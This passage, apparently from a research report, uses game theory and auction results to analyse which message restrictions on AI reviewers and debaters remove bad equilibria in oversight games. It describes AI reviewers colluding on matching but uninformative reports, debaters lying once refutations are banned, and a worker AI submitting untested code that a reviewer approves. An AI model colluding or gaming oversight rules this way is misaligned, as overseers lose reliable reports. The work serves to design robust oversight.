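Some related conditions deal with this uncertainty directly. Basu and Weibull (1991), in *Strategy subsets closed under rational behavior*, define a curb set as a restriction that contains *all* of each player's best replies to any belief that the others will keep to the restriction. Any equilibrium of the game restricted to a curb set, including one in which players randomise, is also an equilibrium of the full game. Voorneveld (2002) relaxes the condition to "prep sets", which need to contain only one of each player's best replies to each such belief. Tercieux and Voorneveld (2009), in *The cutting power of preparation*, compare a prep set to a suitcase packed for different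 kinds of weather without duplicate items. Kalai and Samet had earlier studied sets of randomised strategies that contain a best reply for each player to every combination of strategies in the set. They describe a proposal to keep to such a set as self-enforcing.

| Condition on the restriction | What the others might do | What the permitted set must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Only weakly dominated messages go | anything, permitted or not | one fixed substitute for each forbidden message |
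| Milchtaich's condition | any permitted messages | one fixed substitute for each forbidden message |
| Outcome closure (payoff version) | any permitted messages | a substitute, which may vary with the others' messages |
| Prep set | any belief about permitted messages | at least one best reply |
| Curb set | any belief about permitted messages | every best reply |

For an overseer, keeping one best reply differs from keeping all of them only when best replies tie. In a game from Basu and Weibull, the first player has two strategies and the second plays left or right. The first strategy always earns the first player 1, while the second earns 1 if the other player goes left and 0 if it goes right. Restricting the players to the first strategy and left is tight, but the result is not a curb set, because the first player could switch to its forbidden strategy and lose nothing. Under a tight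 restriction, an agent that expects the others to comply gains nothing by breaking a rule, but it may also lose nothing. Under a curb set, such an agent always loses something by sending a forbidden message.

Curb sets also suit systems that learn, because agents that start inside one and move only to best replies to what the others might do inside it never leave. Voorneveld describes a model of adaptive play that settles in the smallest prep sets. But the curb condition is stronger than the prep condition and can be too demanding to use. Tercieux and Voorneveld find coordination games in which the smallest curb set is the entire game, so a designer who insisted on a curb set could not forbid anything.

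In the review game the distinction makes no difference, because the best reply to each message is unique and the restrictions that satisfy closure are also curb sets. Forbidding V remains safe even if each reviewer is unsure whether the other will send T or L, since T earns 2 either way.

### Keeping the good equilibria

Closure ensures that a restriction adds no new equilibria, but it doesn't guarantee which of the existing ones remain. In the review table, for example, closure holds if the rules allow only V, because V is the best reply to V. The restriction is also tight, and no reviewer would gain by breaking it, but the only equilibrium left is the useless one.

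Deleting options never creates a new profitable switch, so an equilibrium survives a restriction whenever all the messages it uses remain available. If the restriction is tight, meaning that it adds no new equilibria, the equilibria of the simplified mechanism are exactly the original equilibria that use only permitted messages. The worst equilibrium after a tight restriction is therefore no worse than the worst one before, by whatever measure the overseer prefers, but the best one can be much worse.

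If agents do not randomise, a tight restriction may leave no equilibrium at all. Basu and Weibull discuss another game, in which each of two players has three strategies. The only equilibrium without randomising has both players choosing their first strategy and earning 1 each. If both choose from their second and third strategies, one earns 3 and the other 2, and whoever has 2 can always switch and get 3. Forbidding both players their first strategy satisfies closure and leaves no equilibrium without randomising, so the restriction is trivially tight. If the players randomise evenly between their two remaining strategies, each earns 2.5 on average, and this is an equilibrium of both the original and the restricted game. Dütting and colleagues report tight simplifications of auctions that eliminate every ex-post equilibrium.

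Dütting and colleagues call a simplification total if, for every equilibrium of the original mechanism, the simplified one has an equilibrium with the same outcome and payments. Forbidding L in the review game is total, but forbidding V cannot be, because its purpose is to remove an equilibrium. Dütting and colleagues observe that a designer who wants to select among equilibria has to give up totality and require only that particular good outcomes survive.

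This suggests a way to choose a restriction. The designer first lists every message an honest agent would send in any situation that might arise, and permits them all. For each bad equilibrium, the designer then looks for a message that the equilibrium needs and that no honest agent ever sends. The designer forbids those messages and checks closure for the ones that remain. In the review game, this means permitting T and forbidding V.

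Often there is nothing to find in the second step. For example, the two reviewers who are rewarded for matching reports always write "sound", a message that honest reviewers also need. Every restriction on messages that preserves the honest equilibrium therefore also preserves the useless one, whether or not the restriction is tight.

A designer might instead restrict whole patterns of reports, as the rule about records does, by forbidding a reviewer to pass every program in a batch. But the reviewers could settle on condemning the first program in each batch and passing the rest. Their reports would still always match, and the overseer would still learn nothing from them.

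## What restricted bidding did in auctions

Two reviewers who always write "sound" can keep doing so under any rule that still lets honest reviewers report, because honest reviewers need the same word. Auctions for search advertisements have a similar problem, since an honest bidder might also make the bids in their worst equilibrium. The restriction that removes this equilibrium ties each advertiser's bids together, so that bidding for one position means bidding for all of them, but it doesn't ban any particular amount.

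### One bid for every position

A page of search results has several positions for advertisements, and the higher ones attract more clicks. In a generalised second-price auction, each advertiser bids one amount per click. The highest bidder gets the top position, the second highest gets the next, and so on. For each click, an advertiser pays the next bid below its own. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2016), in *Non-Truthful Position Auctions Are More Robust to Misspecification*, report that Google and Microsoft sell search advertisements this way.

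Milgrom treats this auction as a simplified version of a larger one, in which an advertiser may bid a separate amount for each position. The larger auction sells the positions one at a time from the top. The highest bidder for each position wins it, pays the second-highest bid, and drops out before the next sale. A single bid per click in the simplified auction stands for a list of bids in the larger one. If the lower of two positions attracts half as many clicks as the top one, a bid of 6 per click counts as 6 for the top position and 3 for the lower one.

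Suppose advertisers A, B and C value a click at 10, 6 and 4. There are two positions, with click rates of 1 and 0.5, so the lower position is worth 5, 3 and 2 to them. In the larger auction, A can bid 10 for the top position only, B can bid 10 for the lower position only, and C can stay out. Each position has one bidder, so the second-highest bid is zero and A and B pay nothing. A cannot do better. B would have to pay 10 for the top position, which is worth 6 to B, and C would have to pay 10 for either position. None of them gains by changing their bids, so this is an equilibrium in which the seller earns nothing.

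The zero-revenue equilibrium doesn't require anyone to exaggerate. B could bid its true value of 3 for the lower position, and C would still stay out. The price is zero because B doesn't also bid for the top position and C doesn't bid for the lower one. Those bids would lose, but they would make A and B pay. Milgrom links such bad equilibria to "failures to make losing bids". A losing bid earns the bidder nothing, so even a tiny cost of bidding discourages it. Dütting and colleagues note that the zero-revenue equilibrium then becomes the only one.

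With a single bid per click, an advertiser can't bid for the top position without also bidding for the lower one. The advertiser left without a position could take the lower one by slightly outbidding its holder, and would then pay the former holder's bid for each click. In equilibrium this can't be profitable, so the holder must have bid at least what a click is worth to the excluded advertiser, which is 4 or more. The same bid sets the price of the top position, so the seller earns at least 4. Bids of 10, 4 and 0 from A, B and C form an equilibrium that earns exactly 4.

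### Why the single bid adds no equilibria

Outcome closure holds here. Suppose A and C make single bids of 10 and 4 per click. In the larger auction, these count as 10 and 4 for the top position, and as 5 and 2 for the lower one. Whatever separate bids B makes for the two positions, it can only get the top position for 10, the lower position for 2, or nothing. A single bid above 10, between 4 and 10, or below 4 gives B the same three results at the same prices. This works for any number of positions, because an advertiser's own bid determines which position it gets, while the others' bids determine what it pays. An advertiser whose rivals make single bids therefore never needs separate bids, and the restriction is tight.

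This argument does not depend on B's values, so it holds even for an advertiser whose values do not follow the click rates. The single bid therefore satisfies even Milgrom's payoff-free version of closure, which the ban on vague reports in the review game does not.

The argument assumes that an advertiser cares only about its own position and price. Bids of 10, 5 and 4 are an equilibrium under that assumption. Suppose C also takes a little pleasure in seeing A pay more. With separate bids for each position, C could bid just under 10 for the top position alone. C would lose, but A's price would rise from 5 to nearly 10 at no cost to C. With a single bid, C could raise A's price only by outbidding B, and would then pay 5 per click for clicks worth 4. If C's spite is too weak to justify that loss, the bids are still an equilibrium of the single-bid auction but not of the auction with separate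 bids. Debaters are rivals by design, so a designer who borrows this kind of restriction has to account for each agent's interest in how the others do when checking closure.

Tying messages together could also work for reviewers. Suppose an overseer judges each report by comparing it with another report on the same code, and two reviewers may choose which parts of a program to report on. They can divide the program between them so that no part gets two reports. Requiring every report to cover the whole program would prevent this. But each reviewer would then have to read twice as much code, whereas a single bid takes advertisers no extra effort. If the reward for the extra reading is not worth the effort, a reviewer would gain by breaking the rule, so the rule is a blocking restriction.

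### What the single bid leaves in place

Economists often compare such auctions with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which bidders may bid on every position and each winner pays the value the others lose because it takes part, as measured by their bids. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. In the example, A would pay 5, because without A, B would move up and gain 3, and C would take the lower position and gain 2. B would pay 2, because without B, C would gain 2. These standard payments add up to 7. The VCG auction still has the zero-revenue equilibrium, even though truthful bidding is dominant.

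The single-bid auction keeps an equilibrium with the standard positions and payments, but it has other equilibria as well.

| Bids per click (A, B, C) | Top position | Lower position | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 4 | A pays 5 | B pays 2 | 7 |
| 10, 4, 0 | A pays 4 | B pays 0 | 4 |
| 10, 3, 6 | A pays 6 | C pays 1.5 | 7.5 |

In the last row, C holds a position that B values more. Dütting and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this would last. B could raise its bid from 3 to 5. B would still have no position, but C would then pay 5 for clicks worth 4 to it, and would do better to bid less than B. B would then get the lower position for at most 5 per click, less than its value of 6. Such moves exist whenever the positions do not go to the advertisers who value them most, so Dütting and colleagues concentrate on efficient equilibria, in which the positions do.

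This reasoning does not rule out low revenue, because the zero-revenue equilibrium is efficient. Earlier analyses of the auction ruled out low revenue by assuming that an advertiser who envies the one above will raise that rival's price. Dütting and colleagues object that the advertiser may prefer to leave the price alone, as part of a tacit understanding that keeps everyone's prices low.

The single bid also doesn't guarantee much revenue. If C valued a click at only 0.1, bids of 10, 0.1 and 0 would be an equilibrium with revenue of 0.1, while the standard payments would total 3.1. Dütting and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large. The minimum revenue depends on how much the excluded advertiser would gain by stepping in. Similarly, if an overseer relies on a third AI system to challenge two that are colluding, the threat is only as strong as the third system's reward for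 a successful challenge.

### When the auctioneer does not know the click rates

The single bid relies on the auctioneer knowing the relative values of the positions. In a case that Dütting and colleagues take from Milgrom, some people click out of curiosity and never buy, so the auctioneer counts clicks that have no value to advertisers and its rates may be wrong. Suppose it assumes a rate of 0.3 for the lower position when the true rate is 0.5. C would have to bid about 6.7 per click to make B pay the standard 2 for that position, and B would have to bid 5 to make A pay the standard 5. But C would then outrank B, so the auction can't produce the standard outcome.

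A VCG auction with single bids can fail in the same way. Milgrom found conditions under which the second-price auction keeps the standard outcome despite such errors but the VCG auction does not, and argued that this made the second-price auction superior. Dütting and colleagues doubt that advertisers' bids would meet those conditions in practice, and point out that another simplification of the VCG auction might do better.

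Dütting and colleagues' own solution ignores click rates. Each advertiser makes one flat offer for whichever position it gets, and pays the next-highest offer. In the example, offers of 10, 5 and 2 give the standard positions and payments. They prove that this auction adds no equilibria and keeps the standard outcome whatever the true click rates are. The seller also always earns something if there are at least two advertisers and two positions. In every efficient equilibrium, the seller earns at least half of the standard payments for all positions except the top one.

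The proof of that bound relies on each offer being high enough to deter lower-ranked advertisers from moving up. Applying this condition at every second position down the page gives a lower bound on the offer that contains every other term of the standard payment. A second lower bound contains the remaining terms. Together the two bounds contain the whole payment, so each offer is at least half the standard payment for the position its bidder holds. However, an offer sets the price of the position *above*, and the highest offer sets no price, so the guarantee leaves out one position's payment. In the example, the bound guarantees revenue of at least 1, and the lowest equilibrium revenue is 2. With correct click rates, the per-click auction guaranteed 4, so this seller would give up some guaranteed revenue for protection against wrong estimates.

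No simplification of the VCG auction can match this. Dütting and colleagues prove that any simplification that keeps the standard outcome under all possible click rates also has efficient equilibria with revenue as close to zero as one likes. This is because some bids are necessary under one set of click rates and harmful under another. If the lower position attracted almost no clicks, A would need to bid 10 for the top position and almost nothing for the lower one. If both positions attracted almost the same number of clicks, an advertiser might need to bid about 3 for each. An auctioneer who doesn't know the click rates has to permit both kinds of bid.

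At the true rates of 1 and 0.5, A can then bid 10 and 0, B can bid 3 and 3, and C can bid nothing. A pays nothing because B's bids imply that B would gain nothing by moving up, and B pays nothing because nobody else has bid for the lower position. None of them gains by switching.

An overseer who doesn't know whether a program is faulty must likewise permit both "sound" and "faulty". In the advertising case, changing the payment rule worked when restricting bids under the VCG rule could not. If every restriction that keeps honest play in an oversight game also keeps the bad equilibrium, the rewards may need to change too.

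Dütting and colleagues (2016) compare the second-price and VCG auctions when the auctioneer uses estimated click rates. If the bidders know each other's values, the second-price auction has an efficient equilibrium for a wider range of estimates, and the VCG auction can fail to have one even when the estimates are only slightly wrong. They suggest that simpler payments help the second-price auction, because each position's price depends on only one bid. In a VCG auction, a single bid can affect what many advertisers pay, so an error is harder to correct.

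### Bids on packages of items

When an auction sells several items, bidders may want to bid on packages of them, and the number of possible packages doubles with each additional item. Milgrom shows that the seller can safely refuse all package bids when winners pay what they bid. Suppose the other bidders' highest bids for two items are 5 and 4. A bidder could win both with a package bid of 12 or with separate bids of 7 and 5, and would pay the same total either way.

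VCG package auctions need a more careful restriction. *Bundling Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions* (Holzman, Kfir-Dahav and colleagues, 2001) studies bidders who may bid on every package but choose to report their true values for only some. For any other package, they report the value of the best chosen package inside it. This bidding is a bundling equilibrium if no bidder would gain by bidding differently, whatever the others' values. Holzman and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium in every such auction exactly when the chosen packages form a quasi-field. A quasi-field includes the empty package, the package of all remaining items for each package in it, and the combination of any two of its packages that share no items.

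Dütting and colleagues show that the same condition determines which packages an auctioneer can exclude. Restricting bids to packages that form a quasi-field is tight, and with three or more bidders, no other choice of packages is tight.

Some restrictions add equilibria that the full auction lacks. Suppose a seller offers a northern and a southern licence, and accepts bids on the northern one or on the pair, but not on the southern one alone. One bidder bids 3 for the north. Two others want only the south, which they value at 1 and 2, so they bid those amounts for the pair. The first bidder wins the north, and at most one of the others can receive the leftover southern licence. In the full auction, whoever misses out would gain by bidding for the south alone, because nobody else has. The restricted auction doesn't allow that bid, so the outcome is an equilibrium. The problem disappears if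 the seller accepts bids only on the pair. Nobody has then bid for the north alone, so a bidder would gain nothing from being able to bid for the south alone.

The full auction has many bundling equilibria, and bidders may disagree about which is best. Dütting and colleagues describe an example with three bidders, three items and two quasi-fields of four packages each. Under the first quasi-field, the bidders receive items worth 6 to them and the seller earns 1. Under the second, the items are worth 5 and the seller earns 3. Two bidders prefer the first and the third prefers the second, so they have no obvious way to choose. If the seller permits bids only on the packages in one quasi-field, bidding truthfully on them becomes a dominant strategy. If that still leaves too many packages for bidders to evaluate, they could settle on a smaller quasi-field within the permitted one.

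Tightness limits how finely the seller can divide the items. With 16 packages, one of them empty, the seller could offer 15 separate lots, but a quasi-field of that size can contain at most 4, because it must also include every combination of them. *Ex-Post Equilibrium and VCG Mechanisms* (2012) also notes that the earlier results assume an extra item never makes a package worth less. Without that assumption, there are ex-post equilibria in which bidders bid on different sets of packages that are not quasi-fields.

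### What the bidders know about each other

The favourable results for the single bid assume complete information, meaning that the advertisers know each other's values. The zero-revenue equilibrium also depends on this assumption. B does not compete for the top position and C stays out because both know they would lose. If they were unsure, they would have reason to bid up to their true values in case they won, and those bids would make A and B pay.

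The good equilibrium of the single-bid auction needs complete information too, because B's bid of 5 depends on C's value as well as its own. Suppose B knows only that a click is worth 6 to it, and wants one bid that supports an efficient equilibrium whatever the others' values are. A rival that values a click at slightly more than 6 should prefer the top position at the price B's bid sets, and a rival that values it at slightly less should prefer the lower one. This requires B to bid 3 if C bids 0, but 5 if C bids 4.

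Dütting and colleagues show that with at least three advertisers and two positions, the single-bid second-price auction has no efficient ex-post equilibrium, even if its click rates are correct. The restriction is still tight. The single-bid VCG auction has an efficient ex-post equilibrium only if its click rates are exactly right. Restricting bids is also less necessary here, because every efficient ex-post equilibrium of the full VCG auction already has the standard payments if the advertisers' values follow some common set of click rates.

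Package auctions show a similar contrast. With complete information, Dütting and colleagues find that a VCG auction can limit each bidder to as many package bids as there are bidders without adding any Nash equilibrium or losing any equilibrium outcome. A bidder needs one bid for the package it will win and, for each rival, one for the package it would win if that rival were absent, since that bid helps determine what the rival pays. With three bidders and 20 items, each bidder needs three bids. If these bidders know only their own values, an efficient ex-post equilibrium can require a bidder to distinguish between more than a million packages.

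A restriction that works when bidders know each other's values can therefore fail when they do not. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2013), in *Expressiveness and Robustness of First-Price Position Auctions*, looked for an advertising auction that gives good outcomes in both cases. Among the standard formats, only a first-price auction in which each advertiser makes several bids does so. Multiple bids are necessary even when a single number fully describes an advertiser's values.

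Two AI reviewers that are copies of one model and read the same program come close to complete information, because each can work out what the other is likely to report. This makes it easier for them to coordinate on a useless equilibrium, but it also makes a good equilibrium more likely to survive a restriction. Reviewers who have seen different files are more like bidders who know only their own values, so a designer who tests a restriction on identical copies would need to check again that honest reporting remains an equilibrium before using the restriction with such reviewers.

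## Mixed strategies, private information and turn-taking

Outcome closure relies on each agent being able to predict the others' messages and choose its own accordingly, because the permitted substitute for a forbidden message may depend on what the others send. Identical copies of a model may be able to predict each other's messages, but a debater often cannot predict its opponent's, since the opponent may randomise, may know something the debater does not, or may not have spoken yet.

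### Opponents who randomise

Suppose agent 2 will raise either objection a or objection b, and agent 1 has to submit its evidence before learning which. Evidence A answers only a, evidence B answers only b, and evidence X answers both. This invented game is zero-sum, and the table gives agent 1's payoffs.

| Agent 1 sends | Agent 2 sends a | Agent 2 sends b |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 0 |
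| B | 0 | 2 |

Agent 1 can guarantee itself 2 by sending X and can never get more, so the value of the game is 2. If the rules forbid X, closure holds, because A does as well as X against a, and B does as well as X against b. But agent 2 now does best by raising the objection agent 1 has not answered, and agent 1 does best by answering the one agent 2 raises. In the only equilibrium, each chooses between its two messages with equal probability, and agent 1 gets 1 on average. This is not an equilibrium of the original game, where agent 1 would switch to X and get 2.

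The example doesn't contradict Milgrom's theorem, which covers only agents who send one message with certainty. The restricted game has no equilibrium of that kind, so banning X adds none. But when agents randomise, closure against single messages offers very little protection. Suppose there are ten possible objections, a separate piece of evidence to answer each, and X, which answers them all. Agent 1 wins if its evidence answers the objection. Banning X reduces its win rate from 100% to 10%, even though closure against single messages still holds.

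The remedy is to require closure against mixtures. For every agent i, every combination σ₋ᵢ of mixed strategies that the others can form from permitted messages, and every forbidden message f, there must be a permitted message g with

uᵢ(g, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(f, σ₋ᵢ),

where the payoffs are now averages. The substitute g may depend on the probabilities the others use, but not on the messages they happen to draw. With this condition, the earlier four-step proof also works for agents who randomise. In a finite game, it is the condition for the prep sets that Tercieux and Voorneveld study.

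The two checks give different results when X pays more than 1 but no more than 2. Against an even mix of a and b, A and B each earn 1 on average, and against any other mix one of them earns more. Forbidding X therefore satisfies closure against mixtures only if X pays 1 or less, while it satisfies closure against single messages as long as X pays 2 or less. If X pays 1.5, for example, the ban satisfies closure against single messages but still adds an equilibrium.

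Milchtaich's condition, which requires one fixed substitute for each forbidden message, also rules out this failure, because a substitute that does at least as well against each permitted message does at least as well on average. He shows that this holds even when the other agents' choices are correlated, which matters if an agent faces several copies of one model that tend to make the same choice. But the condition excludes some harmless restrictions. In one of his zero-sum examples, a player has a safe strategy that always earns 1 and two risky ones. Each risky strategy earns 3 against a different one of the opponent's two strategies and 0 against the other. Neither does at least as well as the safe strategy against both, so the condition does not allow banning the safe strategy. The ban would add no equilibria, though, because one of the risky strategies earns at least 1.5 on average against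 any mix the opponent uses.

For two agents, a computer can check closure against mixtures quickly. Benisch, Davis and Sandholm (2014), in *Algorithms for Closed Under Rational Behavior (CURB) Sets*, use a linear program to find out whether a strategy is ever a best reply to some mix of the opponent's strategies. A small change adapts it to closure. For a forbidden message f, the program looks for probabilities p(c) on the opponent's permitted messages c that make t as large as possible, subject to

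Σ p(c) [u(f, c) − u(g, c)] ≥ t for every permitted message g.

The sum runs over all the opponent's permitted messages. If t cannot be positive for any forbidden message of either agent, the restriction is closed against mixtures. Otherwise, the largest t is the most an agent could gain by breaking the rule, which is the δ in the bound for almost closed restrictions. In the evidence game, the program would give p = ½ for each objection and t = 1.

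Benisch and colleagues also give a method for building a restriction up from a single strategy. The method adds all the opponent's best replies to that strategy, then all the best replies to any mix of those, and continues until there is nothing to add. The result is the smallest curb set that contains the starting strategy, so a designer could start from an honest strategy and see what else the rules would have to permit. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of strategies, but even a short debate has an enormous number of them, so the method suits small models of a debate better than a debate in natural language. With three agents, the constraints also become quadratic, because an agent's average payoff depends on products of the other two agents' probabilities.

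### Agents who know different things

An opponent who never randomises can still be unpredictable if its message depends on something only it knows. The usual solution concept here is Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent maximises its average payoff given what it knows and how likely it thinks each possibility is. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) distinguishes mechanisms in which truthful reporting is a Bayesian equilibrium from "strategy-proof" ones, in which truthful reporting is a best reply whatever the others do.

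In the evidence game, suppose agent 2 has read one of two files, with equal probability, and can raise only the objection that file supports. Agent 1 does not know which file agent 2 has read. If the rules forbid X, agent 1 gets 1 on average whether it sends A or B, so always sending A is a Bayesian equilibrium of the restricted game. It is not an equilibrium of the original game, because agent 1 could get 2 from X. Neither agent randomises, but agent 1 faces the same uncertainty as before.

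Ex-post equilibria avoid the problem. They require a best reply in every case, so the ordinary proof covers them, as Dütting and colleagues noted. In the evidence game, always sending A is not part of an ex-post equilibrium, because agent 1 would do better by sending B when the objection is b. Always sending B fails for the same reason. The restricted game therefore has no ex-post equilibrium, so the ban on X is tight in the ex-post sense. But the original game had one, in which agent 1 sends X. The ban removes it and leaves only worse Bayesian equilibria.

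Designers of oversight games should probably worry more about Bayesian equilibria, because training rewards a system's average score over many questions and opponents. A system that learns to maximise that average can settle on a message that is wrong in half the cases, as agent 1 does.

Uncertainty about the facts can also turn a harmless ban into a blocking restriction. Suppose a reviewer reports that a program is "sound", "faulty" or "unclear", and a later test reveals the truth. A correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and "unclear" earns 0.7. A reviewer who knows the truth earns more from the correct verdict than from "unclear", so forbidding "unclear" satisfies closure for that reviewer. But a reviewer who is only 60% sure that the program is faulty would earn 0.7 from "unclear" and an average of 0.6 from "faulty". Under the ban, this reviewer reports "faulty", and the overseer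 cannot tell whether the reviewer was certain. The ban is harmless only if reviewers are always at least 70% sure of one verdict.

With private information, closure has to hold for every joint belief an agent might have about the facts and the others' messages. A single substitute that does at least as well as the forbidden message in every case is enough. In the earlier review game, where T identifies the fault, L blames a working line and V is vague, T is such a substitute for V once the rules forbid V to both reviewers. But this assumes that each reviewer has found the fault, since a reviewer who hasn't cannot send T.

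Even the single bid per click in advertising auctions, which is tight under complete information, fails the stronger test. Suppose advertiser B values a click at 6, and the lower of two positions gets half as many clicks as the top one. B's two rivals make single bids of either 10 and 5 per click or 4.5 and 0, with equal probability. B would prefer the lower position in both cases. B must bid above 5 to get it in the first case, but that bid would win the top position in the second. B's best single bid is therefore below 4.5. It wins nothing in the first case and earns 1.5 on average. If B could bid separately for each position, it could bid nothing for the top one and 5.5 per click for the lower one, and earn 1.75 on average.

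### Games played in turns

Debaters usually hear each other's arguments before they reply, which can restore the foresight that closure relies on. If agent 1 submits its evidence after hearing the objection, it can follow the plan "A after a, B after b" and always earn 2. Agent 1 then loses nothing when X is forbidden, even if agent 2 randomises.

Taking turns raises a different problem, because a strategy in such a game is a complete plan. *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2024) defines a strategy as selecting a choice at every point where the agent might have to move, including points that play never reaches. If the rules forbid a message, a plan for the restricted game contains no reply to it. To check whether the plan is part of an equilibrium of the original game, someone must first add the missing replies, and the answer can depend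 on which replies they add.

Suppose a worker system submits code to a reviewer system, with or without tests. Code with tests earns the worker 1 and the reviewer 2. If the worker leaves out the tests, the reviewer can reject the code, which earns both of them 0, or approve it, which earns the worker 2 and the reviewer 1. In the restricted game, the worker must include tests. To apply the restricted game's solution to the original game, the reviewer's plan must also include a response to untested code. If that response is to reject it, the two plans are a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because the worker would get 0 by leaving out the tests. If the response is to approve it, they are not an equilibrium, because the worker would get 2.

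However, the threat to reject is not credible, because the reviewer does better by approving untested code once it arrives. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to be an equilibrium from every point of the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the original game, the worker submits untested code and the reviewer approves it. The rule therefore looks tight if a designer may complete the plans with any replies, but it is a blocking restriction if the reviewer would reply in its own interest.

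For trained systems, even subgame perfection may be too strong an assumption. A reviewer trained only on code with tests has not been trained to respond to code without them, so it might respond either way. A cautious designer would want the restricted equilibrium to remain an equilibrium however the reviewer responds to untested code, and the rule about tests does not meet that standard.

If agents move one at a time and see all earlier moves, a designer can check whether a restriction creates new subgame-perfect equilibria by working backwards. At each point that permitted moves can reach, the designer works out what would follow each forbidden message if everyone then played a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the original game. If no agent would gain by sending a forbidden message on its turn, the restricted equilibrium together with those replies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the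 original game.

Milchtaich considers rules that forbid particular moves at particular points. He proves that if his one-substitute condition holds from every point of the game onwards, at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium of the full game obeys such a rule. The result does not cover rules that link an agent's choices at different points, such as requiring the agent to be consistent from one turn to the next.

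Milchtaich's analysis of the centipede game shows that a restriction of this kind may change little. Two players take turns to stop or continue. Whoever stops on turn k gets 2ᵏ and the other gets a third of that, so the total doubles each turn. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both players plan to stop at their first opportunity, so the first player stops at once and they get 2 and ⅔. Milchtaich finds that the restrictions satisfying his condition are exactly those that require both players to stop by some given turn, which doesn't affect this outcome. A rule against stopping on the first two turns would be better for both players. The first would then stop on turn 3, and they would get 8 and about 2.7. But the second player could get 4 by breaking the rule and stopping on turn 2, so someone would have to enforce it.

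The economist Shengwu Li's pruning principle also concerns deleting moves from games with turns, when agents have obviously dominant strategies. As Arribillaga and colleagues explain, a strategy is obviously dominant if, whenever the agent has to choose, the worst outcome that could follow from keeping to the strategy is at least as good as the best that could follow from departing from it. According to the pruning principle, if each agent has such a strategy for everything it might privately know, a designer can delete all the moves these strategies never lead to, and what remains of the strategies will still be obviously dominant. This is because deleting moves cannot make the worst outcome from keeping to a strategy any worse, or the best outcome from departing from it any better.

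Pruning thus preserves a good equilibrium of the original game, while tightness ensures that the restricted game has no new equilibria. The difference matters for moves that are never used but keep the other agent honest. Suppose the first debater makes a true or a false claim. If the claim is false, the second debater can refute it and win for certain, or let it pass. If nobody refutes the claim, each debater wins half the time. In every equilibrium the first debater tells the truth, because the second would refute a false claim, so refutations never occur.

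The pruning principle would delete false claims and refutations together, which is harmless. But a designer who cannot recognise false claims in advance can delete only the refutations. The honest equilibrium survives this ban too, because a true claim still wins half the time. However, a false claim now wins just as often, so the ban creates equilibria in which the first debater lies.

### Why a tight restriction cannot change who wins

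In two-player zero-sum debates, threats to punish are always credible, because the reply that hurts the opponent most is also the best one for the agent making it. The problem of empty threats in the code review example doesn't arise. Zero-sum games also have a single value, which limits what a tight restriction can do. The result below follows from the definitions and is not a published theorem about debate.

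Suppose the first debater's payoff is v in every equilibrium of the original game, and a tight restriction leaves at least one equilibrium m. Because the restriction is tight, m is also an equilibrium of the original game, where it gives the first debater v. Permitted combinations keep their outcomes, so m also gives the first debater v in the restricted game. Both games therefore have the same value. If payoffs are chances of winning, a tight restriction can change which arguments the debaters use, but not their chances of winning.

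The assumption that an equilibrium remains is mild, because every game with finitely many messages has an equilibrium if the agents may randomise. In a closely related theorem, Milchtaich proves that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium, every restriction that satisfies his one-substitute condition keeps at least one of the game's equilibria and therefore its value.

This is discouraging for designers who hope to help an honest debater win more often. When one debater has to defend the truth and the other a falsehood, the incentive to break a restriction is always at least as large as the improvement it brings. Suppose the honest debater wins 60% of the time in equilibrium, and a restriction raises this to 80%. By the definition of the value, whatever strategy the honest debater uses, a dishonest one with access to every message can hold its win rate to 60% or less. The dishonest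 debater would therefore gain at least 20 percentage points by breaking the rule in the restricted equilibrium.

Small failures of closure have a correspondingly small effect on the win rate. Suppose that, in every equilibrium of the restricted game, the first debater could gain at most δ₁ by breaking the rules and the second at most δ₂. Let w be the value of the restricted game. The second debater's restricted strategy then holds the first to at most w + δ₁ in the original game, and the first debater's restricted strategy guarantees it at least w − δ₂. So v lies between these two numbers, which means that

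v − δ₁ ≤ w ≤ v + δ₂.

In the evidence game, v is 2, w is 1 and δ₁ is 1, so the ban on X lowers the value by the full amount the bound allows. In a zero-sum game, a small δ means that the agents' payoffs change little, although the debaters' arguments may still change completely. In games that are not zero-sum, payoffs can change a lot even when δ is arbitrarily small.

An unchanged win rate is not evidence that a restriction is tight. When the designer forbids refutations, each debater still wins half the time but can now make false claims safely.

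The result also depends on the game being zero-sum and on the judge treating permitted exchanges as it did before the restriction. The review game is not zero-sum, and forbidding V there is tight but removes the equilibrium in which both reviewers earn 1.5, leaving only the one in which both earn 2. If a judge learns that the rules forbid refutations and begins to distrust unchallenged claims, the outcomes of permitted exchanges change and the result no longer applies.

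In the original form of debate, both agents choose their own answers. If the rules treat them alike, the value of the game is one half with or without a restriction, so the win rate doesn't show whether the restriction helps. That depends on which answers remain possible in equilibrium. If a false answer does exactly as well as a true one and relies on a message that no honest debater needs, forbidding that message can remove the false answer without giving anyone a reason to break the rule. But if false answers win more often than true ones when every message is available, a restriction that makes honesty win will need enforcement.

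## Limits on how many arguments a debater may present

Every debate has to end, so its rules limit how much the debaters can say. A limit on the number of arguments must be enforced whenever a debater would gain from presenting one more. In the small debates that economists have analysed, we can count the wrong verdicts under a limit and the cases in which a debater would want to break it.

### Five facts and two arguments

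In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a listener who must choose between two outcomes and wants the one that most of five facts support. Each fact is equally likely to support either outcome, independently of the others, so all 32 combinations are equally likely. The listener knows none of the facts, but two debaters know them all. Each debater wants a different outcome, regardless of the facts. Each can present only facts that support its own outcome, and presenting a fact proves it, so the debaters cannot lie.

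In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two arguments in the whole debate because arguments use up time and the listener's attention. In court, for example, a party has to bring witnesses. The limit prevents a debater with three facts on its side from settling the matter by presenting all three.

The designer chooses who speaks when and sets a persuasion rule, which determines the verdict for every possible exchange. The debaters then play a zero-sum game in each state. A state counts as one mistake if the wrong side always wins and half a mistake if it wins half the time.

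| Who speaks | A best persuasion rule | Mistakes in 32 states |
|---|---|---|
| One debater presents two facts | The speaker wins if both facts come from {1, 2, 3} or both from {4, 5} | 4 |
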